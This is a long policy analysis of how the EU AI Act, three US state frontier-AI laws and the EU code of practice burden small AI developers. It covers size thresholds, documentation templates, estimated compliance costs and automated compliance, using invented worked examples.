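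### Reliefs for SMEs and small mid-caps

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The July 2026 amendments extended several of the AI Act's reliefs to small mid-caps. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

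| Relief or fine | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified elements of the quality management system | Only without partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to the AI Office's test environment, if it sets one up | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for breaking high-risk duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower | Same |
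| Highest fine for a prohibited practice | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is lower | Whichever is higher |
| Highest fine for breaking model duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same |

The simplified quality management system was previously open only to firms with fewer than ten employees. The final law extends it to other SMEs but keeps the condition on partner and linked companies. BEUC had proposed this compromise as a fallback. The simplified system's value depends on guidelines that the Commission must still write and that must not lower the level of protection.

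The reliefs mostly concern high-risk products. None of them reduces a small developer's duties for a general-purpose model. The lower fine ceilings don't apply to those duties either, because the article on fines for model providers has no exception for SMEs and the July amendments didn't add one. A model developer with €1 million in revenue therefore faces a maximum fine of €15 million, while a seller of hiring software with the same revenue faces a maximum of €30,000. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a small developer close to the maximum, but the developer's investors and insurers may still ask about the maximum.

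### The three state laws

The three American laws combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. A developer that exceeds only the computing threshold has a few duties, and one that exceeds both has all of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

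| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

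New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The Illinois text requires a smaller frontier developer's transparency report to include only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties section names only large developers, so a smaller one that missed a deadline would apparently face no fine under it.

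The Illinois text is unclear about fine-tuning. It counts the computing used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, but omits the California and New York wording that refers to computing the developer itself has used. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 operations could therefore arguably become a frontier developer in Illinois. It would still have only the light duties, but it might need a lawyer to confirm that.

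Critics also object to having separate state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law to override it. The frontier laws are a weak example of the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated. A lab that writes one safety framework and reports every incident within 72 hours can meet most of the requirements in all three. Illinois also bars its cities from adding their own rules for frontier models.

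The remaining differences affect companies with more than $500 million in revenue. State laws on chatbots, children and high-risk uses are a bigger concern for small firms. Engine, an association for start-ups, identifies these as the main areas of new legislation in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). It adds that rules for the largest models still affect the start-ups that build on them. That is plausible because a lab can pass on its costs, but a large lab has many customers, so the cost to each should be small.

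A federal law might not change much for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act with the state laws and finds that its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports closely match theirs. A ten-person company would gain from a federal law only if that law also replaced state rules on the products small companies sell.

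### Four companies under the rules

The table applies these laws to four invented companies. The first sells software that ranks job applicants. The second fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model described above and sells a writing assistant. The third has trained a model just above the EU threshold and sells access to it. The fourth is a frontier lab.

| | Hiring-software company | Start-up fine-tuning an open model | Mid-sized developer | Frontier lab |
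|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 25 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Revenue | €1 million | €3 million | €60 million | €20 billion |
| Own training compute (FLOP) | None | 4.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| EU model duties | None | None | All, including testing | All, including testing |
| EU high-risk duties | All | None | None | Only for any high-risk products |
| Duties under the three state laws | None | None | None | All |
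| Compliance cost in the earlier examples | €162,000 | Little | €1.25 million | Unknown |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 16% | Close to zero | 2.1% | 0.5% if it spent €100 million |
| Highest EU fine for these duties | €30,000 | €90,000 | €15 million | €600 million |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 3% | 3% | 25% | 3% |

The smallest company pays the largest share of its revenue, even though it hasn't trained a model. The €162,000 is the compliance cost of a first product for a firm with no quality management system, before any savings from the new simplified procedures. Those procedures would have to cut the cost by about seven-eighths to bring it down to 2.1% of revenue, the mid-sized developer's share.

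The start-up that fine-tunes an open model does best, but only because of its product. It must tell users when they are dealing with a machine and mark the text its model generates, and a breach could cost it up to €90,000. If it used the same model to rank job applicants, it would take on all the high-risk duties.

The mid-sized developer has too many staff to be an SME but qualifies as a small mid-cap. That status doesn't reduce the duties that apply to its models, and its maximum fine is a far larger share of its revenue than the frontier lab's is.

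### Duties that follow the product's use

Appenzeller and Perault want legislators to regulate how companies use AI instead of how they develop it. The AI Act's high-risk rules do roughly that, and they impose the heaviest burden in the table on the smallest company. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) argues that use-based rules can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, citing the AI Act as an example. The use-based regulation a16z prefers would therefore help small firms only if it also had a size threshold, which the high-risk rules lack.

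A small firm can sometimes avoid the duties by changing what its product does. The Act exempts software in its listed sensitive areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that copies applicants' addresses into a spreadsheet could qualify. The Act always treats profiling in these areas as high-risk, so the exemption would not cover a program that profiles applicants to rank them. The seller decides whether its product qualifies, but it must document its reasoning, register the product, and show regulators the assessment if they ask.

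The July amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now clearly excludes software that times a lift's stops to save electricity, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone, but it covers software that detects a worn cable. This change could help a small industrial firm more than any relief based on size, because a product outside the high-risk category needs no quality management system under the Act.

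Large sellers can use the high-risk boundary to their advantage. If a company clearly specifies that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, it has no duty to help a customer that does so anyway. That customer becomes the provider and has to comply without the original seller's documentation. Big software companies can put such a clause in their standard terms, and a small firm that wanted to adapt their products for hiring would have to find another supplier.

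### Whether cliff edges discourage growth

A threshold can discourage growth if crossing it brings a large cost at once. Some American companies stayed below $75 million in public float to avoid an audit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In France, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found firms clustering just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin.

The EU's computing threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is probably the most abrupt in the AI laws. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would pay about €16.4 million for chips and €1.25 million for the minimal testing programme priced earlier. Cutting the run by 5% would save €800,000 on chips and the whole cost of testing, and the model would be almost as good. A developer planning to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to halve its run to stay below the threshold. It has much less reason to do so, because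 testing adds only 4% to its €31 million chip bill. The threshold is therefore more likely to produce a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP than to stop ambitious developers from growing.

The $500 million revenue threshold should have less effect. Suppose the extra state duties cost a company $5 million a year and it earns a 20% profit on additional sales. Another $25 million in sales would cover the cost, so only a company that expected to stay between $500 million and $525 million would gain by staying below the threshold. Few AI companies plan to grow by less than 5%. The timing could still be awkward, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that passed $500 million during 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029. Illinois would give it 90 days before the audit duty began, but the duty to have a safety framework has no similar delay.

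The EU says it extended some SME relief to small mid-caps partly to smooth the transition for firms that grow past 250 employees. A firm that outgrows SME status now keeps the simplified documentation form and the lower fine ceiling for high-risk duties, but loses the simplified quality management system. It also has time to prepare, because it loses SME status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row.

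The extension to small mid-caps moves some of the threshold's effects to larger companies. For a company with €150 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaking high-risk duties rises from €4.5 million to €15 million when it stops being a small mid-cap. The higher maximum costs nothing if the company complies. The company's only immediate cost is longer documentation, which is unlikely to influence a decision about hiring the 750th employee.

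### Thresholds that age

A fixed computing threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP for €2 million by 2032. Appenzeller and Perault point to a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters. By 2025, that threshold would have covered most commercial models.

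The state threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, but smaller developers will reach it too as computing gets cheaper. This matters less in the states, because a small developer that passes the threshold has only the light duties until its revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU has no revenue test for models, so cheaper computing will make developers with little money more likely to face the full testing duties.

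Legislators can update the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements its law. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Parliament and member states then have three months to object and can extend that to six. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that regulators could keep pace with AI even with such powers.

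It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly benign models. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, because more harmless models will pass it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because developers can achieve the same dangerous ability with less computing. If legislators raise the threshold every time small developers approach it, they could exempt models more capable than those that first worried them. A threshold that tracked the leading models would have this problem too.

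### Revenue thresholds and the small developer with a dangerous model

A16z's strongest argument for revenue thresholds is ability to pay. Appenzeller and Perault argue that a company with substantial revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may need to spend heavily on training before it has sold anything. They also consider revenue thresholds easier to administer than those based on compute or training cost. They think a $5 million revenue threshold proposed in Colorado is far too low, since a start-up could pass it while still losing money. One alternative they suggest is the $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on large online platforms, which would exempt nearly every AI developer.

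A developer's revenue doesn't measure how much damage its model could do. A small developer may also have less financial reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test would reduce the expected damage by $5 million, five times its cost. A developer with $10 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it would expect to save money by running the test. A developer with $20 million in assets would go bankrupt, so the test would reduce its own expected loss by only $100,000, and it would save money by skipping the test. Its founders may care about more than money, but an exemption based on revenue relies on their conscience where their financial incentive to be careful is weakest.

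The state laws leave this gap open. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts and report incidents, but it doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities. Closing the gap with the minimal testing programme would add less than 1% to the cost of the chips for a 10^26 run, which is about €156 million at the price used here.

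Distilled models are a harder case. If a start-up spends €10,000 on computing to copy some of a frontier model's hacking skills, the same programme would cost 125 times as much as the training run. The model would need testing, but neither its developer's revenue nor the computing used to train it would show that. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but only if somebody had noticed its capabilities.

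## Whether model cards and documentation templates save small firms work

A small firm without an exemption can still save money if someone else has worked out what its paperwork should contain. The model card is the oldest widely used attempt to do this in AI, and some of today's legal forms derive from it.

### From research proposal to legal form

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a card of one or two pages with each trained model, with nine headings ranging from the model's details to caveats about its use.

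"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts the most emphasis on test results for separate groups of people. Suppose a program that screens job applicants is right about 92% of them. It could be right about 95% of 900 younger applicants but only 65% of 100 older ones, and an employer who saw only the overall figure would miss the problem. One of the paper's two sample cards breaks down a smile detector's errors by age and gender.

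Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models, later turned the card into a fill-in template, and frontier labs began publishing much longer "system cards". In 2023, researchers led by Rishi Bommasani started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the first edition influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements. Bommasani then became vice-chair of the group that wrote the EU code's Model Documentation Form, and Nuria Oliver was a co-chair.

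### The Model Documentation Form

The form is part of the code's transparency chapter. A company that signs the code must have all the listed information on file when it puts a general-purpose model on the market, but it may use a different layout. The answers go to the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and the downstream providers that build on the model.

| Fields | What the developer states | Who sees the answer |
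|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, release dates, any earlier model that this one modifies | All three |
| Authenticity | Proof of where the model comes from | AI Office, national authorities |
| Basic design | Architecture, types of input and output | All three |
| Exact size | Number of parameters | AI Office |
| Approximate size | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion parameters | National authorities, downstream providers |
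| Use | Intended or banned uses, suitable kinds of product | All three |
| Integration | Tools, hardware and software needed | Downstream providers |
| Training | Main steps, methods and reasons for design choices | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data | Types of data and where they came from | All three |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computing needed to run the model | AI Office, national authorities |

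The developer also describes on the form how it obtained, selected and cleaned its data, what it did about unsuitable sources and biases, and how it measured its use of computing. Many of the written answers have recommended lengths, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on the training process.

Developers should give downstream providers their part of the form without waiting for a request. The authorities get their part only if the AI Office requests it, and each request must state its legal basis and cover only what the authority strictly needs. Many small developers may therefore never send the authorities' part to anyone, but they must still have it ready, keep it up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's launch.

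If a developer can't estimate its energy use because its cloud provider won't disclose enough, it can enter "N/A" on the form and say what information is missing.

The documentation form in the EU's code of practice has no field for error rates or other test results, which were central to Mitchell's model card proposal. A company that builds hiring software on a model can read which uses the developer intended, but the form won't show whether the model rates older applicants lower. The company can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's limitations or comply with the AI Act. A developer that has signed the code must normally answer within 14 days, though it may protect trade secrets. The company has to test its own product anyway, so the form saves it some investigation but little testing.

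### The public summary of training data

Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. The Commission issued a template for this in July 2025. The provider describes its public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and explains how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The Model Documentation Form uses the template's definitions of data sources, so a developer can reuse part of its work on one document in the other.

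A large provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, while an SME must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If both scraped 200,000 domains, the large provider lists 20,000 and the SME lists 1,000.

The SME's list is 95% shorter but takes almost as much work to produce, because the same script can print 1,000 names or 20,000. Most of the work is in keeping the web address of every page. A developer that deleted the addresses, or bought a dataset without them, will struggle to produce a list of either length.

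### The simplified form for high-risk products

Small firms with high-risk products will get a simplified form for their technical documentation. The original AI Act already provided for this, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 11* shows, and the July 2026 amendments extended it to small mid-caps. The Commission does not seem to have published the form yet. It has asked for comments on a draft of another template, for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make.

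The delay matters because a firm that wants to provide simplified information must use the Commission's own form. Until that form exists, a careful start-up has to prepare the full file. The duties for hiring software begin in December 2027, so the Commission still has time, but a firm designing a product now must already decide which tests to run and which records to keep.

The amended law lets smaller firms present the required elements "in a simplified manner" but removes none of them. They include how the firm built and tested the system, how well it performs, how the firm manages its risks, and how it will monitor the product after sale. A form can shorten each answer from five pages to half a page, but the firm still has to run the tests.

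Outside assessors must accept the form, which should help a small maker of medical devices whose assessor would prefer more documentation. The rule does not help sellers of hiring software, because they assess themselves. They need to know whether a regulator will find the short version sufficient, and the law still requires documentation that is "clear and comprehensive".

### The hours in a worked example

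A template mostly saves writing time, so the example below counts the hours spent writing separately from the hours spent finding the facts. All the hours are invented. The developer has 12 staff and €1 million in revenue, and has trained a general-purpose model using well under 10^25 FLOP. It sells the model under a commercial licence, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply.

| Task | Finding out | Writing, without the form | Writing, with the form |
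|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what to record | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Identity and design | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Use and integration | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| Training process | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| Data | 80 | 30 | 12 |
| Computing and energy | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Total hours | 132 | 138 | 40 |

The form cuts writing time by 71%, but total time falls only from 270 hours to 172, or 36%. At €40 an hour, the rate the European Commission used in 2025, the cost drops from €10,800 to €6,880, or from 1.1% of revenue to 0.7%. At twice that rate, the form would save the firm about €7,800.

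Even without a form, this burden is small compared with the 16% of revenue in the earlier example of a first high-risk product. The duties for models below the EU's testing threshold cost so little to meet that no template could save much.

Good records would save this developer nearly as much work as the form does. If its engineers had noted the source of each dataset as they collected it, the 80 hours spent on data might have been 10. A form is most useful to a developer that reads it before training, because it shows the engineers what to log. A developer that first opens it the week before launch gets help only with the writing and has to reconstruct any information it didn't log.

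The form also leaves out the time spent answering customers' questions. If 30 customers a year each send questions that take two hours to answer, the developer spends 60 hours answering them, more than it spent writing. These hours grow with sales, so they don't put small developers at the same disadvantage.

### What developers fill in and what they leave blank

Studies of voluntary model cards give some support to the distinction between writing down what a developer already knows and finding out what it doesn't. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model reaches its answers. A developer already knows its model's architecture but would need to do research to say much about interpretability.

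A larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (July 2026), found a similar pattern. It examined machine-readable lists of models' components and properties, generated from what developers had published. Nearly all the lists identified the model, but there were major gaps in information on limitations, safety and datasets. Only 19 lists included energy consumption.

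High cost is only one possible reason for a blank field. Many people who upload models to Hugging Face are students or hobbyists with no customers and no legal duty to document anything, and some developers would rather not describe their model's weaknesses. A firm that could be fined for leaving fields blank would presumably fill in more of them.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared company model cards, cards on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and ordinary GitHub documentation that did not mention model cards. The ordinary documentation explained intended use at least as well as the companies' cards, but rarely discussed ethics. This suggests that a template's headings add little on topics developers already know to cover, but prompt them to write about topics they would otherwise omit. For a small firm, covering those extra topics means more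 work as well as better documentation.

Filled-in cards can also mislead. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 sentiment-classification models with the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. About 80% lacked detailed information on the model, its training or its evaluation. The study also measured the models' performance, which about 88% of the developers had overstated in their cards.

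Documentation may bring in users, which would offset some of its cost. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that the most downloaded models had longer cards. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the models' weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. However, the 2022 study found that popular models on Hugging Face were no more completely documented than others. Downloads of free models are also weak evidence of what paying customers want.

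Large developers also leave gaps in what they disclose, even though they don't lack staff. In the 2025 edition of the transparency index, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release.

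The index measures what companies make public, and a company may hold a complete file that it shows only to regulators. Even so, the range from 14 to 95 suggests that willingness matters more than money, at least among large companies. A better template won't persuade a company to reveal what it wants to hide. The 2024 edition did have some effect on willing companies. Fourteen submitted standardised reports, and some disclosed new information.

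All these figures describe what developers wrote, and none measures the hours they spent. The best test would be to give similar small firms the same documentation task, provide half of them with a template, and record how long each firm takes.

### The Commission's €2.5 million

The staff working document that accompanied the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act contains the closest thing to an official estimate of the savings. The Commission expected that giving small mid-caps the simplified treatment would save them €2.5 million a year in total. All the AI Act changes together would save businesses up to about €429.5 million, so the documentation relief accounts for less than 0.6% of the savings.

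The calculation has three factors:

25% × €8,000 × 1,250 companies = €2.5 million

Each company would save €2,000 per high-risk system if its €8,000 cost fell by 25%. The €8,000 combines the 2021 impact assessment's figures for documentation and for informing users. The staff assume the 25% reduction, which they call conservative, and cite no test of a shorter form.

The number of companies seems to contain a mistake. The staff start with 38,000 small mid-caps, of which they say 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and 10% of the developers have high-risk systems:

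38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520

That is fewer than half of the 1,250 companies in the document, and it reduces the saving to about €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives 1,267 companies, so the staff probably forgot to apply it. They did include the equivalent step when they estimated that 7,000 more small and medium-sized firms could use a simplified quality management system, but they didn't estimate how many euros that would save.

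The €1 million and €2.5 million figures both exclude SMEs, because SMEs already had a right to simplified documentation. If the form saved the ten-person hiring-software company the same €2,000, its first-year cost would fall from €162,000 to €160,000. A firm that already had a quality system would save about 5% of its €37,000 cost.

Most of the €429.5 million in expected savings has little to do with forms. Up to €204 million comes from delaying the high-risk duties until standards are ready, and another €222.75 million comes from dropping the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, at €1,000 for each company that uses AI. But the final law only softened that duty. Firms must still take steps to improve their staff's knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level, so they will probably save less than the Commission expected.

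Before the law passed, the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that the Commission had counted savings but no costs, although its own guidelines say that an estimate of savings should also consider indirect costs and lost benefits. Its example is a proposal to stop requiring firms to register products they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. This would have saved each firm €100, or two and a half hours' work, but made it harder for authorities to find firms that had misclassified their products. Legislators kept the requirement.

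The same objection could apply to a shorter technical file. Suppose it saves a start-up €2,000, but 50 customers each spend an extra hour, at €40, asking about what it leaves out. The customers' time costs €2,000, which cancels the saving, and the start-up also has to spend time answering them. If nobody misses the omitted details, the whole €2,000 is a real saving. The Commission's calculation gives the same result in both cases.

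### Leaving the paperwork to AI

AI could reduce these costs much further than a template could. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, including red-teaming, safety tests, incident monitoring, transparency reports and correspondence with regulators. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, which makes their agreement here more interesting.

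They do not expect the cost to reach zero. AI can't replace human participants in a test that requires them, guard a data centre or shorten a months-long waiting period set by law.

In the worked example, their argument means that templates matter less for saving labour. If AI does four-fifths of the writing, the developer spends about 28 hours writing without the form and 8 with it, so the form saves 20 hours instead of 98. With both AI and the form, the total is 140 hours, because the developer still has to spend 132 finding out the facts. If the developer's logs are good enough for an AI agent to collect half of those facts, the total falls to 74 hours. A common format would still help readers who want to compare models.

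O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. In their illustration, a law on models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found a suitable automatic test. The test would have to be available to every company covered by the law for at most $10,000 per model, and wrongly flag or wrongly clear no more than 1% of models. The price cap would protect small developers directly, whereas a revenue threshold exempts only some of them. For comparison, the minimal testing programme priced earlier costs €1.25 million, though it covers four risks.

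A test with a 1% error rate could still cause trouble for small developers. Suppose regulators test 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test catches nearly all 10, but it also flags about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. About half of the flagged developers would have to show that the test was wrong, probably by hiring the expensive human experts it was meant to replace.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger can also come too late. If models become dangerous before anybody builds a cheap test, the law will not be in force when people need it most. Legislators who worry more about premature rules than about late ones will find the idea more attractive.

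Today's models can draft a report from a developer's records. O'Keefe and Frazier do not measure how much any firm has saved, but they cite compliance professionals who say AI tools already help them. They advise some scepticism about companies that claim to automate compliance, since those companies are looking for customers.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) describe a fully automatic system, which is still a plan. An "Inspector" program would check an AI system against the law, and a "Mechanic" program would fix any violations, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining a model. The cycle would repeat until the Inspector found no violations. Marino and Lane set out what each program should do and propose a way to measure its performance. To show that manual compliance is too expensive, they cite the 17% and €400,000 figures, which both come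 from the 2021 study for the Commission.

Marino and Lane's design depends on complete and current information about the AI system. If the Inspector lacks a relevant fact, it may classify an unlawful product as compliant. Some facts will come from outside suppliers, such as the company that sold the training data, and Marino and Lane describe verifying this information remotely as an open problem. A small firm that builds on other companies' models and data would face that problem more often than a lab that controls most of its own development.

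### Documents that satisfy a checker and inform nobody

When software checks documentation, a firm can write it to satisfy the software. A program that checks only whether the limitations field is full will accept "the model may make mistakes", which is true of every model and useless to a hospital. The 2026 study of Hugging Face models warns that counting filled fields can overstate the quality of documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* includes an automatic pipeline for scoring model cards, and a developer that knew how such a pipeline worked could raise its score without doing any more testing.

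Automation on both sides could make this worse. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine regulators' AI systems answering questions from companies' AI systems almost instantly, which would help a start-up that now waits months for guidance. But if one system writes the file and another approves it, nobody may notice that the error rates are wrong. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving some legal protection to companies that use approved compliance software and denying it to any company that gives the software misleading information, but somebody would still have to discover the deception.

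The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed that firms report each piece of data once and that AI help the authorities use it, according to an October 2026 article by Stanciuc in The Next Web. This would save small firms from entering the same facts under several laws, but any wrong answer would reach every authority that receives the data.

The AI Act's lower fines for small firms make spot checks a weaker remedy. The hiring-software company's maximum fine is €30,000, so if regulators examine one such firm in twenty each year and always notice invented test results, its expected fine is at most €1,500 a year. In the 2021 study, testing a product's accuracy and robustness costs €10,733. On fines alone, regulators would have to examine more than a third of such firms each year before honest testing cost less than inventing results. Regulators can also order a product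 off the market, which would hurt a company with a single product far more than a €30,000 fine.

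## Whether the EU code of practice helps small developers or favours large ones

The EU code of practice has a transparency chapter with a documentation form, a copyright chapter for all model developers, and a safety chapter for systemic-risk models. Nearly all the expensive work is in the safety chapter, which most small developers will never need. A small developer that does train a systemic-risk model gets some relief because of its size, but one of the chapter's main shortcuts works much better for an established lab.

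### How the experts wrote the code

In July 2024, the European Commission's AI Office called for participants. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. They published their second draft on 19 December, their third on 11 March 2025 and the final code on 10 July. Participants could comment at online meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks.

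Taking part was free, so the main cost was staff time. If a small firm's employee spent ten days on each of the three drafts at €400 a day, the firm paid €12,000. That is 1.2% of revenue for a firm with revenue of €1 million, compared with 5% for the half-time committee expert in the earlier European standards example.

Model developers had better access to the code's chairs than other participants. The European Commission planned from the start to invite developers to separate workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly for them. It promised to share the minutes with all participants, but *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, says participants never received them. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

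About 350 other organisations, including small firms, could attend only the general meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during a meeting. A workshop for civil society took place only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

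Near the end, the Commission also gave leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Nemitz and Oueslati. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. But Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

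Access to the workshops depended on what a company made, so a small model developer could qualify while a ten-person firm building hiring software could not. But a small developer might have only one person following the whole process, while a large lab could send lawyers, engineers and lobbyists.

Campaigners also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, and several large technology companies were paying members of CEPS. According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. This work could have influenced which comments the chairs noticed, but there is no evidence that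 it changed the code's text.

The clearest signs of large companies' influence are rules that became weaker. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. Developers also no longer had to check the copyright status of other companies' datasets, only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

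These changes may be bad for the public, but they lower costs for small developers too. A ten-person company would have struggled more than Google to investigate a dataset containing millions of works. A small firm may need a lawyer to explain what counts as reasonable under the softer wording. Still, the changes are poor evidence that large companies used the code to raise their rivals' costs.

### Who has signed

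Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. At least four of the original signatories have therefore left the list, which includes no reasons for the departures.

The list doesn't include the companies' sizes either, so the sorting below is an estimate based on ownership and general reputation. Some of the smaller companies could belong in a different row.

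| Likely size | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large, or owned by a large company | Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow |
| Probably too large to be an SME | Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Mistral AI, WRITER |
| Possibly an SME or small mid-cap | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, LINAGORA |
| Probably an SME | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, Pleias |

On this estimate, between five and eight of the 21 signatories are small firms, so it is possible for small firms to sign. Their signatures aren't evidence that signing saves them money, since a small company may also sign for the publicity of appearing beside Google.

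Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that the EU's approach to AI was mistaken, according to Euronews. xAI objected that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions went too far. xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

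The refusals also weaken the idea that large companies got the code they wanted. Meta had a place in the provider workshops and lobbied for changes, yet found the result unacceptable. Apple was also on the workshop list and has not signed.

Small signatories mostly need the first two chapters. According to The Decoder, the copyright chapter requires a developer to respect websites' instructions to data-collecting programs, use technical measures to keep its model from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a contact and a way to complain. These are largely fixed costs, but a developer that refuses to sign must still comply with EU copyright law and have a policy for doing so. Developers that sign can use the code to design that policy instead of doing it alone.

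The European Commission says a developer without a systemic-risk model may opt into the safety chapter voluntarily, in which case it names the models it will apply the measures to. A start-up might do this to reassure a bank or hospital, but it would take on a large cost that the law doesn't impose.

### What the safety chapter gives smaller firms

The chapter's small-firm clauses apply to SMEs and small mid-caps. The mid-sized developer in the earlier comparison, with 300 staff, €60 million in revenue and a model just above 10^25 FLOP, would qualify. The savings in the table are based on invented salaries and hours, except the last, which comes from the earlier testing programme.

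| Relief | Possible saving for this developer | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from some reporting | Unknown | The text only says it may happen |
| Less detail in the Model Report | €15,000 per model | Fairly certain |
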